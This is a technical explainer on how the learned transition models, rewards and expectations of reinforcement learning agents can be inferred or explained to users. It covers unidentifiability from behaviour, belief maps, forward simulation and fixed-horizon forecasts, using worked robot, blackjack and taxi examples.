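# Explaining an agent's learned transition model and reward function to the people who use it

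## Why behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's model or its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used it to train programs that play chess and video games, and to control robots. The trained agent doesn't give users reasons for its actions, so explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply them. Part of that field deals with what the agent has learned about the effects of its actions, and with the reward that its designers trained it to collect. Both are hidden from users, and together they determine most of what the agent does.

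Watching an agent is a poor way to find out its learned transition model or its reward function, because many combinations of the two produce exactly the same actions.

### The parts of an agent

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The world is always in some state s, which for a delivery robot might be its position and whether it still carries the parcel. When the agent takes an action a, the transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a positive or negative number to taking action a in state s. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

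The agent's training aims at the sum of rewards over time, so a step that costs something now can still be the right one. Many designers also discount: they multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is six steps away counts for about 5.3. The Q-value of an action is the total (discounted) reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that always picks the best action,

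Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. The reward and the transition probabilities go into the formula separately and come out as one number. Someone who sees only that number, or only the action that it leads to, cannot tell how much each contributed.

The P in the formula can mean the world's real transition probabilities or the agent's learned estimate of them, which may differ. Model-based agents store this estimate explicitly, as a learned transition model, and use it to plan. (Many authors call it a "world model", but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.) Model-free agents don't store such an estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known model-free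 method, the agent acts, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts its stored Q-value towards what it has just experienced. A robot trained this way would store no crash probability, only a lower Q-value for the corridor where it used to crash.

### Two robots, one route

A delivery robot can take a short corridor of 2 steps or a long one of 6. Its reward is −1 for each step and +10 for a delivery. In the short corridor the robot may crash, which gives −10 and prevents the delivery. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot receives the −1 for both steps even if it crashes.

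The long route is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The short route is worth 10 − 2 = 8 without a crash and −10 − 2 = −12 with one, so with crash probability p its expected value is 8(1 − p) − 12p = 8 − 20p. The two routes are equally good at p = 0.2, and the robot should take the long route if p is higher.

In Robot A's learned transition model, p is 0.4, so the short route is worth 0 and Robot A takes the long one. In Robot B's model, p is 0.05, which would make the short route worth 7, but Robot B's reward function also subtracts 8 for crossing a carpet in the short corridor. The short route is therefore worth −1, and Robot B takes the long route too.

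Suppose the real crash probability is 0.05 and the owner doesn't care about the carpet. Both robots are then wasting time, and each needs a different repair. The table shows the value of the short route under each repair. The long route is worth 4 in every case.

| | As things stand | After correcting the model to p = 0.05 | After deleting the carpet penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 7 | 0 |
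| Robot B | −1 | −1 | 7 |

Robot A needs experience of the short corridor, but it will not get any by itself because its estimate of the crash probability keeps it out. Robot B would not change its route even after a year of driving in the short corridor. Robot A would need no repair if the real crash probability were 0.4, and Robot B would need none if the owner did want the carpet kept clean.

### What an observer can work out

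If c is the carpet penalty, the short route is worth 8 − 20p − c, and a robot takes the long route whenever 20p + c is greater than 4. This sum is 8 for Robot A and 9 for Robot B, so both take the long route. An observer who has seen a robot take it a thousand times has learned only that 20p + c is greater than 4.

Agents that choose partly at random reveal somewhat more. Under the usual assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely, an observer can calculate the difference between two actions' Q-values from the ratio of their choice frequencies. If Robot A chose this way, an observer could work out that 20p + c = 8. But both p = 0.4 with no carpet penalty and p = 0.05 with a penalty of 7 fit that equation.

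The same problem arises in two fields that try to infer preferences from behaviour, one in economics and one in machine learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and count the unknowns. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 free numbers, but by their count the discount factor, rewards and transition probabilities behind it add up to 321 unknowns, even if the reward of one action in each state is already known.

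Behaviour does not determine the reward either, even when the agent's transition model is known exactly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some of the reasons, including that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and that rescaling a reward changes no decision. Rawat and Rust describe a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. For any function h of the state, the policy stays the same if we add the discounted expected value of h in the next state to each reward and subtract h in the present state. For Robot A, one member of this family gives −4 for entering the short corridor and zero for everything else, including deliveries and crashes. As long as p stays at 0.4, a robot with this reward behaves just like Robot A. If the owner makes the corridor safer and both robots learn that p is now 0.05, Robot A switches to the short route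 and the other robot doesn't. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour today can therefore lead to different behaviour after the world changes, and users who need an explanation are often asking about such a change.

An observer who knows the reward from outside information can infer the model from behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis in which economists could estimate servers' beliefs about their own serves because a server plainly wants to win the game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies the same idea to people playing a computer game. Its algorithm uses their actions on tasks with known goals to estimate how each player thinks the game responds to the controls, then uses that estimate to infer what the player wants in new tasks. The estimated dynamics explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did. Play that looked clumsy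 was close to sensible given the player's mistaken model, and the same is true of Robot A's behaviour.

The other way to learn about an agent's model or reward is to change its environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing two agents with the same reward but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount rates is enough to determine that reward up to an added constant. Rolling up the carpet is a simpler version of this test for the two robots, since Robot B then changes its route while Robot A does not. However, the proof assumes that the transition probabilities each agent uses are known, whereas the user of a trained agent wants to find out its transition model as well as its reward.

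The planner, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, is a third unknown. The discussion so far has assumed that the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Any reward function then fits any policy under some planner. For example, a program that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple. Their concern is with human preferences. The problem is milder for an artificial agent if its developers wrote the planning procedure and can read it in the code.

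### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an observer can predict what an agent will do next from data on its past behaviour alone. The paper starts from conditions that favour the observer. The agent maximises a reward that the observer can see. Its internal model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment, a property the paper calls grounding. The observer also has all the data from that environment.

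Bellot and colleagues' running example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 leaves 60% of patients healthy and treatment 0 leaves 40%. The agent then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had without it. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that both match the training data exactly. The first predicts that 80% of the new patients will be healthy with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The second predicts 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. Their predictions differ for patients whose blood pressure the drug has altered, and the training data contain no such patients. An agent with the first model therefore prescribes treatment 1 and an agent with the second prescribes treatment 0, even though both trained on the same records.

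They derive a test from this: an observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative beats it in every internal model that fits the data. For the medical agent, consider the worst case for treatment 1. Patients who had the relevant blood pressure in training and recovered under treatment 1 make up 40% of the total, and only these are certain to do well under it. Patients who had that blood pressure and did not recover under treatment 0 make up 20%, so treatment 0 could succeed with as many as 80%. The guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8. Neither is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Different treatment results would not have changed this, because with only 40% of training patients at the relevant blood pressure, the guaranteed advantage stays below zero. An observer can rule out a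 decision only if the new situation was already common in training.

The two figures get worse under weaker assumptions. If the probabilities in the agent's model may be off by up to 0.1, the figures fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent has learned a proxy reward that agrees with the intended one at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, they are −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent learns only that something about certain variables has changed, both drop to −1, the lowest possible value, whatever the agent and data set. Data from several training environments, however, narrow the range.

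These are the worst cases among all the models that fit the record. An observer who guessed might still be right most of the time, but would have no guarantee of being right. The problem is worse for Robots A and B than for the medical agent, because Robot A's model may be wrong even about the corridors it was trained in.

### When a model can be recovered

An observer can learn more from an agent's behaviour by setting its goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy of any sufficiently capable agent that accepts goals as instructions determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a calculable error, even if the agent is model-free. The observer can set as many goals as needed. Each query offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first move shows which has the better chance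 of success. With enough of these choices, the observer can estimate the probabilities. This method doesn't work for a robot with one built-in reward, because the observer can't give it new goals.

If an agent handles sequences of up to n sub-goals and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error in a transition probability P estimated from its behaviour is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a crash probability of 0.05 and a perfect agent that handles sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, this bound is about 0.044. The estimate could therefore lie anywhere from under 0.01 to over 0.09, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a corridor. Richens and colleagues note that the relative error grows for rare transitions, and accidents tend to be rare. They also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes gives no information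 about the transition probabilities.

They also tried a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same weakness, that real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others, and examines separately for each transition whether the agent's performance supports an accurate estimate.

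The theorem recovers the real dynamics of the environment, but an explanation of Robot A for its users has to include the robot's mistaken 0.4. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm returns the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. An outsider has little means of checking that assumption.

### Kinds of explanation

If behaviour does not reveal an agent's model and reward, an explanation has to draw on them directly. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing and not a named alternative. This is the useful kind for the two robots, because even a perfect global description of their policies would be the same for both. A contrastive explanation would show that Robot A avoids the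 short corridor because of a 40% chance of a crash, and Robot B avoids it because of the carpet.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and observes that the literature has no agreed way of sorting its methods. An earlier survey with the same title, by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), has a classification that suits this subject better. It sorts 49 papers, 12 of which included user studies, by the part of the agent that each one explains. Feature-importance methods show which features of the current state drove an action. Policy-level methods summarise long-term behaviour. The remaining category, "learning process and MDP" (Markov decision process), covers explanations of the learned transition model and the reward, as well as methods that trace a decision back to the training experiences behind it. The survey lists only seven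 papers that model the environment and four that break up the reward. Milani and colleagues add that explanations in this category generally need extra information or learning during training. A developer who wants to offer them therefore has to plan for this before training the agent.

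## Showing users what the agent expects to happen

An owner who asks why Robot A takes the long corridor wants to know what the robot expects to happen in the short one. Developers can get this prediction by running the policy through a transition model and describing the resulting states in words the owner knows. Alternatively, they can have the agent record, as it trains, the future states that went into each Q-value.

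### Running the policy forward

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) develops the first approach on a small grid. An agent has to walk from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each step carries a small penalty, and a forest tile carries a larger one. Traps and a monster end the walk with a large penalty, and the monster moves towards the agent once the agent enters the dangerous area.

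The agent's states are coordinates plus markers for what is in the neighbouring tiles, so the method first uses a set of classifiers (programs that answer yes or no) to translate each state into statements such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". A second function gives the probability of outcomes that the developer chose and labelled as good or bad, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. The agent still trains on the raw states and rewards, so the translation does not change its behaviour.

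The next step is a simulation in which the policy picks an action in the current state, the transition model predicts the next state, and this repeats for n steps. If the agent has no transition model, the developer can train a separate one.

Users tend to ask contrastive questions. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. To simulate the alternative, the method needs a complete policy that follows the user's suggestion. It gets one by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the suggested actions. The bonus shrinks by the factor exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ is set by the developer, so it falls to 37% at distance σ and 2% at 2σ. The simulated agent therefore follows the suggestion at first and then returns to its own policy, which shows realistically what it would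 do after the detour. However, the paper's formula for the size of the bonus looks wrong. It makes the bonus proportional to the difference in immediate reward between the suggested action and the agent's own, which is zero wherever both are ordinary steps. For the agent to follow the suggestion, the bonus must exceed the gap between the two actions' Q-values.

The method then applies the translation to both simulated paths, and a template turns the result into sentences about the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes that will follow. For a contrastive explanation, the method keeps either the consequences found only on the agent's path or those found on just one of the two paths.

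Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey with 82 people, who read pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. When asked what had guided their choice, participants said they preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best next action on this grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also measured only preference and didn't test whether people could predict what the agent would do, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation gives people a better mental model.

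### Whose prediction the user sees

If the transition model is right, a simulation shows what will happen. Whether the simulation also shows what the agent expects depends on where the model came from.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on that model's predictions. The explanation can therefore use the same model that shaped the policy. When a user proposes a different action, the model generates an image of the state that would follow. Singh and colleagues think this is not enough, because the user can usually guess where the action leads. They add a reverse model that generates the situation in which the agent would have chosen the user's action.

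A separately trained model has no such connection to the agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that finds its way by signs. The agent uses the directions on the signs and ignores the distances, but an outsider could use the distances to predict how much reward it will collect. A separate model may likewise predict accurately by using information that doesn't affect the agent's decisions. If the owner of Robot A ran its policy through a separate model with the correct crash probability of 5%, the short corridor would look safe, and the owner still wouldn't know why the robot takes the detour.

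### Likely paths and accumulated errors

If the transition model is probabilistic, each run may turn out differently. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest showing the most probable path, built by taking the most probable transition at every step. This path can leave out the outcome that decided the agent's choice. Robot A expects a crash in the short corridor with probability 0.4, so the most probable path through it has no crash. The owner would read that the short route leads to a delivery in 2 steps and the long route to a delivery in 6, and would conclude that the robot was wrong to take the long one. Robot A changes its route as soon as the crash probability passes 0.2, but the explanation would not include the crash until that probability passed 0.5.

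Even the most probable path becomes unlikely over many steps. If the most likely transition has a probability of 0.9 at every step, a path of 30 such transitions has a 4% chance of happening. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead construct a Markov chain, which keeps every transition with its probability. The chain is harder to describe in a sentence, and a user would still need a separate uncertainty estimate to know whether the probabilities are reliable.

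A learned transition model's errors accumulate over a rollout. If the model predicts the next state correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 55% (0.98³⁰) of its 30-step rollouts will be free of error, compared with 82% of its 10-step rollouts. For 90% of the 30-step rollouts to be free of error, the model would have to predict each step correctly 99.65% of the time.

The 55% is only a rough guide, because real errors are seldom independent. After one wrong prediction, the policy picks an action for a state that the agent wouldn't really be in, and the model may have had little training data on what happens next. Other errors are harmless. For example, a robot that is 10 centimetres further left than predicted will usually reach the same door. A developer should therefore measure the accuracy of whole rollouts at the horizon that users will see.

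### Recording expectations during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, take the second approach, which suits model-free agents because it needs no transition model. The agent stores a belief map, H(s, a), alongside each Q-value. For every state–action pair in the environment, the map records how many times the agent expects to visit that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted.

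The Q-value is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state–action pair. The table shows this calculation for the short corridor with the two delivery robots, again without discounting. It lists events instead of state–action pairs.

| Event in the short corridor | Robot A: expected number | Robot A: reward | Robot B: expected number | Robot B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
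| Step | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Crossing the carpet | 1 | 0 | 1 | −8 |
| Crash | 0.4 | −10 | 0.05 | −10 |
| Delivery | 0.6 | +10 | 0.95 | +10 |
| **Q-value** | | **0** | | **−1** |

The two Q-values are almost the same, but an owner who sees the expected numbers can tell that Robot A expects to crash and Robot B does not.

The agent learns the map by almost the same rule as its Q-values. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where the action with the highest Q-value is m. Q-learning then makes the update

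Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, m) − Q(s, a) ],

where the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new experience. The belief map's update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, m) − H(s, a) ],

where 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the pair (s, a) and zeros everywhere else. In other words, the rule counts a visit where Q-learning counts a reward. The Q-values don't depend on H, so the agent learns the same policy with or without the map.

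Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the two stay consistent. Let R be the map of rewards, and let H · R mean multiplying the two maps entry by entry and adding up. Before training, all Q-values and all entries of H are zero, so H · R = Q holds for every pair. If it holds before an update, then after the update

H_new(s, a) · R = (1 − α) H(s, a) · R + α 1(s, a) · R + αγ H(s′, m) · R
= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α r + αγ Q(s′, m),

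which is exactly the new Q-value. (The paper's main text omits the γ from the last term. This is a slip, and the supplementary proof for a variant called double Q-learning includes it.) The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, the reward for sticking also depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added four extra states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

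*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) credits the idea of storing expected visits to Peter Dayan's 1993 work and uses the same identity between visits, rewards and Q-values. Researchers have mostly used such representations to help agents learn, but Yau and colleagues use them for explanation, so they need the map to match the Q-values throughout training.

### Blackjack with too little experience

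Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with forward simulations on simplified blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses by going over 21. The player held 7 and the dealer showed a 5. One agent was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past moves that an agent trains on repeatedly.

The second agent's belief map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the well-trained agent's did, and Yau and colleagues attribute its habit of sticking early to this belief. The forward simulation looked different because it dealt from the real deck and so showed what happens when this agent plays, whereas the agent had learned its Q-values from the games in its buffer.

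Suppose, for example, that the buffer contains ten hits on a hand of 12 without an ace, five of which went bust. The agent learns a risk of about 50%, but the true risk is 4 in 13, or 31%, because only a ten or a face card takes the hand over 21. A simulation with the real deck would give 31% and make the agent's caution look unfounded. A simulation with a transition model estimated from the same ten hits would give 50%, as a belief map would. The disagreement in blackjack therefore comes from the choice of transition model, and a forward simulation can avoid it by using a model estimated from the agent's own data.

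In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the mismatch had another cause. The physics is deterministic, so every simulation from the same start gave the same path, but the belief map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues explain that the agent receives only a coarse version of the cart's position and speed, so it is much less certain of what comes next.

Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another also gives a contrastive explanation. In a game where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, this revealed two different routes that the agent rated equally good, and one situation in which its second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place. Yau and colleagues judged all of these maps by eye and checked numerically that they reproduced the Q-values, but did not test the maps on users.

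### Where belief maps fail

The consistency proof assumes that Q-values start at zero. Many developers set them high instead to encourage the agent to try every action once, which makes H · R and Q differ from the start. The gap closes with experience, but at a learning rate of 0.1, an action's initial value still has a weight of 35% in its Q-value after ten updates. The actions the agent avoids get the fewest updates, and a user who asks "why not the other route?" is asking about one of these actions.

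A belief map can also be consistent with the agent's Q-values but inaccurate. If the agent has never tried an action, its map for that action is empty and its Q-value is zero. The two agree, but the user learns nothing about where the action leads. Robot A's map would reproduce its Q-value exactly while giving a crash probability eight times too high. That figure is correct as an explanation of Robot A, because the robot did act on it, but an owner could easily mistake it for a fact about the corridor.

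The guarantee does not hold for neural networks. They start from random weights, so the first step of the induction fails, and a second network with its own errors learns the belief map. Yau and colleagues found that the resulting contrasts in the taxi game were similar but "noticeably fuzzier", and they warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention. A developer can at least calculate H · R for each decision and withhold the explanation if the result is far from the Q-value. This test catches only some errors, because many different maps give the same total.

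Belief maps also become very large. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values, so a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000 entries, or 9 million. Yau and colleagues propose keeping a map of only a few concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes a related technique, in which a network predicts future features instead of future states and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If the network also learns the features itself, they may not mean anything to a user. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote that nobody had yet shown that belief maps scale to complex environments. They propose splitting the Q-value by time step instead.

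Even a correct map is easy to misread. With γ = 0.9, a delivery certain to happen in six steps has an entry of 0.53, which a user could mistake for a 53% chance. The map also adds up all future visits without showing their order. Early in the taxi game, the routes to the passenger and the destination overlap, and the map becomes clear only as the taxi gets closer to its goal.

### Can the expectations be recovered after training?

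Yau and colleagues claim that no method applied after training could produce explanations of this kind, so belief maps, or something like them, are necessary. Their proof is a counterexample in which an agent can first move to an upper or a lower state, and its best next action from either one earns a reward of 2. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and someone who looks at the value of the starting state cannot tell which path the agent expects to take.

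This argument about Q-values is sound, but it does not rule out every method. An observer who has the policy and a transition model can simulate the policy in the model. In the counterexample, the policy includes some rule for breaking ties. If the agent always goes up, so does the simulation. If the agent tosses a coin, half of the simulated paths go up and half go down, which is correct.

Simulation after training does not recover the agent's expectations if its training data misrepresented the world, as they did for the blackjack agent with the small buffer. A developer who has kept the buffer could still apply the update rule for H to the stored moves, using the finished Q-values to choose m. This would show what those data imply about the future under the final policy. The information is lost only if the data are gone and nothing else in the agent preserves it.

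*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) explains already trained policies that control computer networks, whose operators will not accept changes that might reduce performance. One such controller chooses the picture quality of a streamed video. Patel and colleagues run the trained policy in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, and train a separate neural network to predict the future totals of picture quality, quality changes and stalling. In one example, the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked nearly identical. The predictions showed that high quality would have caused stalling only in the first state. The method works for any fixed policy, but it needs the simulator and the recordings. It predicts what will happen under the recorded conditions, which may differ from what the controller itself has learned to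 expect.

People can read some agents' expectations from the activity inside their networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to use this activity to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent's network already contained the prediction. By changing the activity, the researchers could also make the agent carry out a different plan, which is evidence that the plan influences its actions. Their method required them to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use, and Sokoban has no randomness.

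Developers can also add forecasts to an existing agent. Towers and colleagues retrained already trained Atari agents to predict their next rewards, with little loss of performance. Strictly speaking, these predictions come from the retrained agent, not the original.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' recovery theorem to agents that accept goals as instructions and act partly at random, but with less precision. In the earlier example with a crash probability of 0.05 and 51 sub-goals, the guaranteed bound on the error rises from about 0.044 to about 0.11, which is too loose to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% one.

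### Predictions written by the agent

Agents built on language models can write down what they expect to happen. *ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to forecast in writing, before each command they run, whether the command will finish properly and whether the test they are working on will pass. For example, before running a script meant to reproduce a bug, the agent forecasts that the test will fail, because the bug should still be there. A checker then compares the forecast with the result, and the agent learns from the difference. Users can read these forecasts without translation and can check the log to see how often earlier ones came true.

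An accurate forecast may still have little influence on the agent's choice. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) examines agents that collect evidence before committing to an answer and write down which answers they still consider possible. On one group of tasks, the baseline agents still listed several possibilities when they gave most of their premature answers, so they did not act on what they had written. When they listed a single answer on insufficient evidence, they followed it in 72% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and task. A developer can check a belief map against the Q-value that determines the agent's choice. No equation links a written forecast to the choice, so the developer has to test separately whether the agent acts on it.

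## Showing what the agent is aiming at in the next few steps

A Q-value does not show when the agent expects its rewards. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, one per step and worth 1 point each, or fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. These values are close, even though the drone reaches its first coin on the second step and the chest only on the fifth. Belief maps don't show timing either. A passenger who watches a taxi drive off in the wrong direction needs to know the order of events, for example that the taxi will refuel before coming back.

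### One value function for each horizon

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, estimate when an event will happen, for any event that a developer can define. The developer first writes an outcome function, which for "refuel" is 1 on every transition where the taxi refuels and 0 on all others. The method then estimates Eₙ(s, a), the probability that the event happens at step n, counting the current step as 0, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

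It does so by way of sums. Let Fₙ(s, a) be the expected number of refuels in the first n steps, with later ones discounted:

Fₙ(s, a) = E₀(s, a) + γ E₁(s, a) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ Eₙ₋₁(s, a).

A separate value function learns each of these sums. When the agent takes action a in state s, sees outcome o (1 or 0) and arrives in s′, the update is

Fₙ(s, a) ← Fₙ(s, a) + α [ o + γ Fₙ₋₁(s′, a′) − Fₙ(s, a) ],

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′, and F₀ is zero everywhere. The sum for n + 1 steps contains exactly one term more than the sum for n steps, so subtracting them isolates that term:

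Eₙ(s, a) = [ Fₙ₊₁(s, a) − Fₙ(s, a) ] / γⁿ.

If the taxi expects 0.10 refuels in its first four steps and 0.75 in its first five, without discounting, it will refuel at step 4 with probability 0.65. (The paper numbers its horizons in two ways that differ by one step. The formulas here keep to one.)

The update rule comes from *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019), which used it to make training more stable. In ordinary Q-learning, a value function learns partly from its own estimates, so errors in those estimates can compound. Here, the value function for each horizon learns from the one for the next shorter horizon, and the shortest learns from observed outcomes. However, computation and storage grow in proportion to the horizon, so six events and 30 steps, as in the taxi experiment below, require 180 value functions.

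Each update needs only one transition, which can come from any source, because the formula takes the next action from the policy. The method can therefore also forecast what follows an action the agent would not choose. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates become correct in the long run if they are stored in tables and the training data keep covering every action in every state. Such data are easy to collect in a simulator but harder to collect in the real world, where a taxi, for example, would have to run out of fuel repeatedly.

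### What the horizon leaves out, and what discounting does to errors

If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, everything after the first H steps can change the total by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and H = 30, that is 0.42 out of a maximum of 10. At γ = 0.99 and the same H, it is 74 out of 100, and the developer would need 459 steps to bring it below 1% of the maximum. The bound assumes that every later outcome is as large as possible and that the task never ends, so it is very pessimistic for a task that usually ends within 30 steps.

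Discounting also makes the subtraction more sensitive to error. The difference between two neighbouring sums shrinks as the horizon grows, so the method divides it by γⁿ to undo the discounting, which also magnifies any error in the difference. If two neighbouring sums are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, their difference is wrong by 0.02. At step 29 with γ = 0.9, the division turns this into an error of 0.42 in a probability.

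The division magnifies errors only if they differ between horizons. In a table where all horizons start at zero and learn from the same transitions at the same rate, the errors at neighbouring horizons match, so the division magnifies nothing. With a neural network they may not match, because each horizon has its own approximation error. The simplest remedy is to leave out discounting, which is safe because a sum over a fixed number of steps is finite. In their experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues trained the agent with γ = 0.99 but used γ = 1 for the forecasts.

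### A taxi with fuel for ten moves

The experiment uses a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off. With each move, the taxi loses 1 point and uses one unit of fuel. With probability 0.1, it gets stuck in traffic and uses the fuel without moving. If it runs out of fuel, it loses 100 points and the trip ends. Ruggeri and colleagues trained an agent by Q-learning and then trained forecasts for six events. The table shows the forecasts for two states that differ only in fuel level.

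| | Fuel 10 | Fuel 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Possible, after early traffic | Steps 4–12 |
| Pickup | Steps 4–5 | Steps 18–23 |
| Drop-off | About steps 9–10 | Steps 23–29 |
| Running out of fuel | Possible at step 10 | Small chance at step 27 |

A user can infer that the agent goes straight to the passenger with 10 units of fuel but refuels first with 9, a rule that appears nowhere in its code. The timings for fuel 10 imply a trip of eight moves. With 10 units, the taxi runs out of fuel if traffic stops it in at least three of ten moves, which has a probability of 7%. With 9 units, two stops in nine moves are enough, and the probability is 23%. A failure loses 100 points plus the 20 for the drop-off, so the expected loss on the direct route is about 8 points with 10 units and 27 with 9. Refueling first delays everything by about 14 steps and loses roughly a point per step, so it is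 worthwhile only with 9 units.

The forecasts also include the probability of traffic at each step, which users can compare with their own experience. Someone who knows that traffic blocks three moves in ten could object at once, because the direct route with fuel 10 would then fail 62% of the time. If the traffic estimate is right and the user still finds the plan too risky, the problem is in the reward function. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using the forecasts this way, for example to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel until the taxi also refuels when its fuel is at 10.

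However, the traffic estimate isn't strictly the agent's, because the forecasts were trained on 5 million further steps in the simulator, ten times as many as the agent had trained on. As with the blackjack agent, a developer who wants to show what the agent had reason to expect should train them on the agent's own data.

In another state, the taxi moves south although it could move east. After moving south, it will most probably pick up the passenger at step 2 and finish at step 7, but it has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Showing users only the most probable path south would leave out this risk. After moving east, the taxi no longer has enough fuel for the trip and has to refuel first. The expected rewards explain why it still goes south, because the eastern route is longer and carries a comparable risk.

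The forecasts give the probability of each event at each step, but not how the events depend on one another. With fuel 10, a user sees a high probability of an early pickup and some probability of refuelling, but cannot tell that the taxi refuels only if traffic stops it early on.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulated taxi is simple enough that Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities exactly. They compared their forecasts with these for all the states the taxi met in 10,000 trips. The mean squared errors ranged from about 0.000004 for running out of fuel to 0.0006 for moves, where a forecast probability was typically off by about 0.02. The worst errors were far larger, reaching 0.28 for actions the agent chose and 0.78 for actions it did not.

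Average error understates how wrong forecasts of this kind can be, because most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps, where a forecast of zero is right. If a forecast is wrong by 0.1 at the one step that matters and correct at the other 29, its mean squared error is only 0.0003. The large errors for unchosen actions are also a problem, because contrastive explanations depend on those forecasts. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "reliable and trustworthy", which is true of the average forecast but not of every forecast a user might see.

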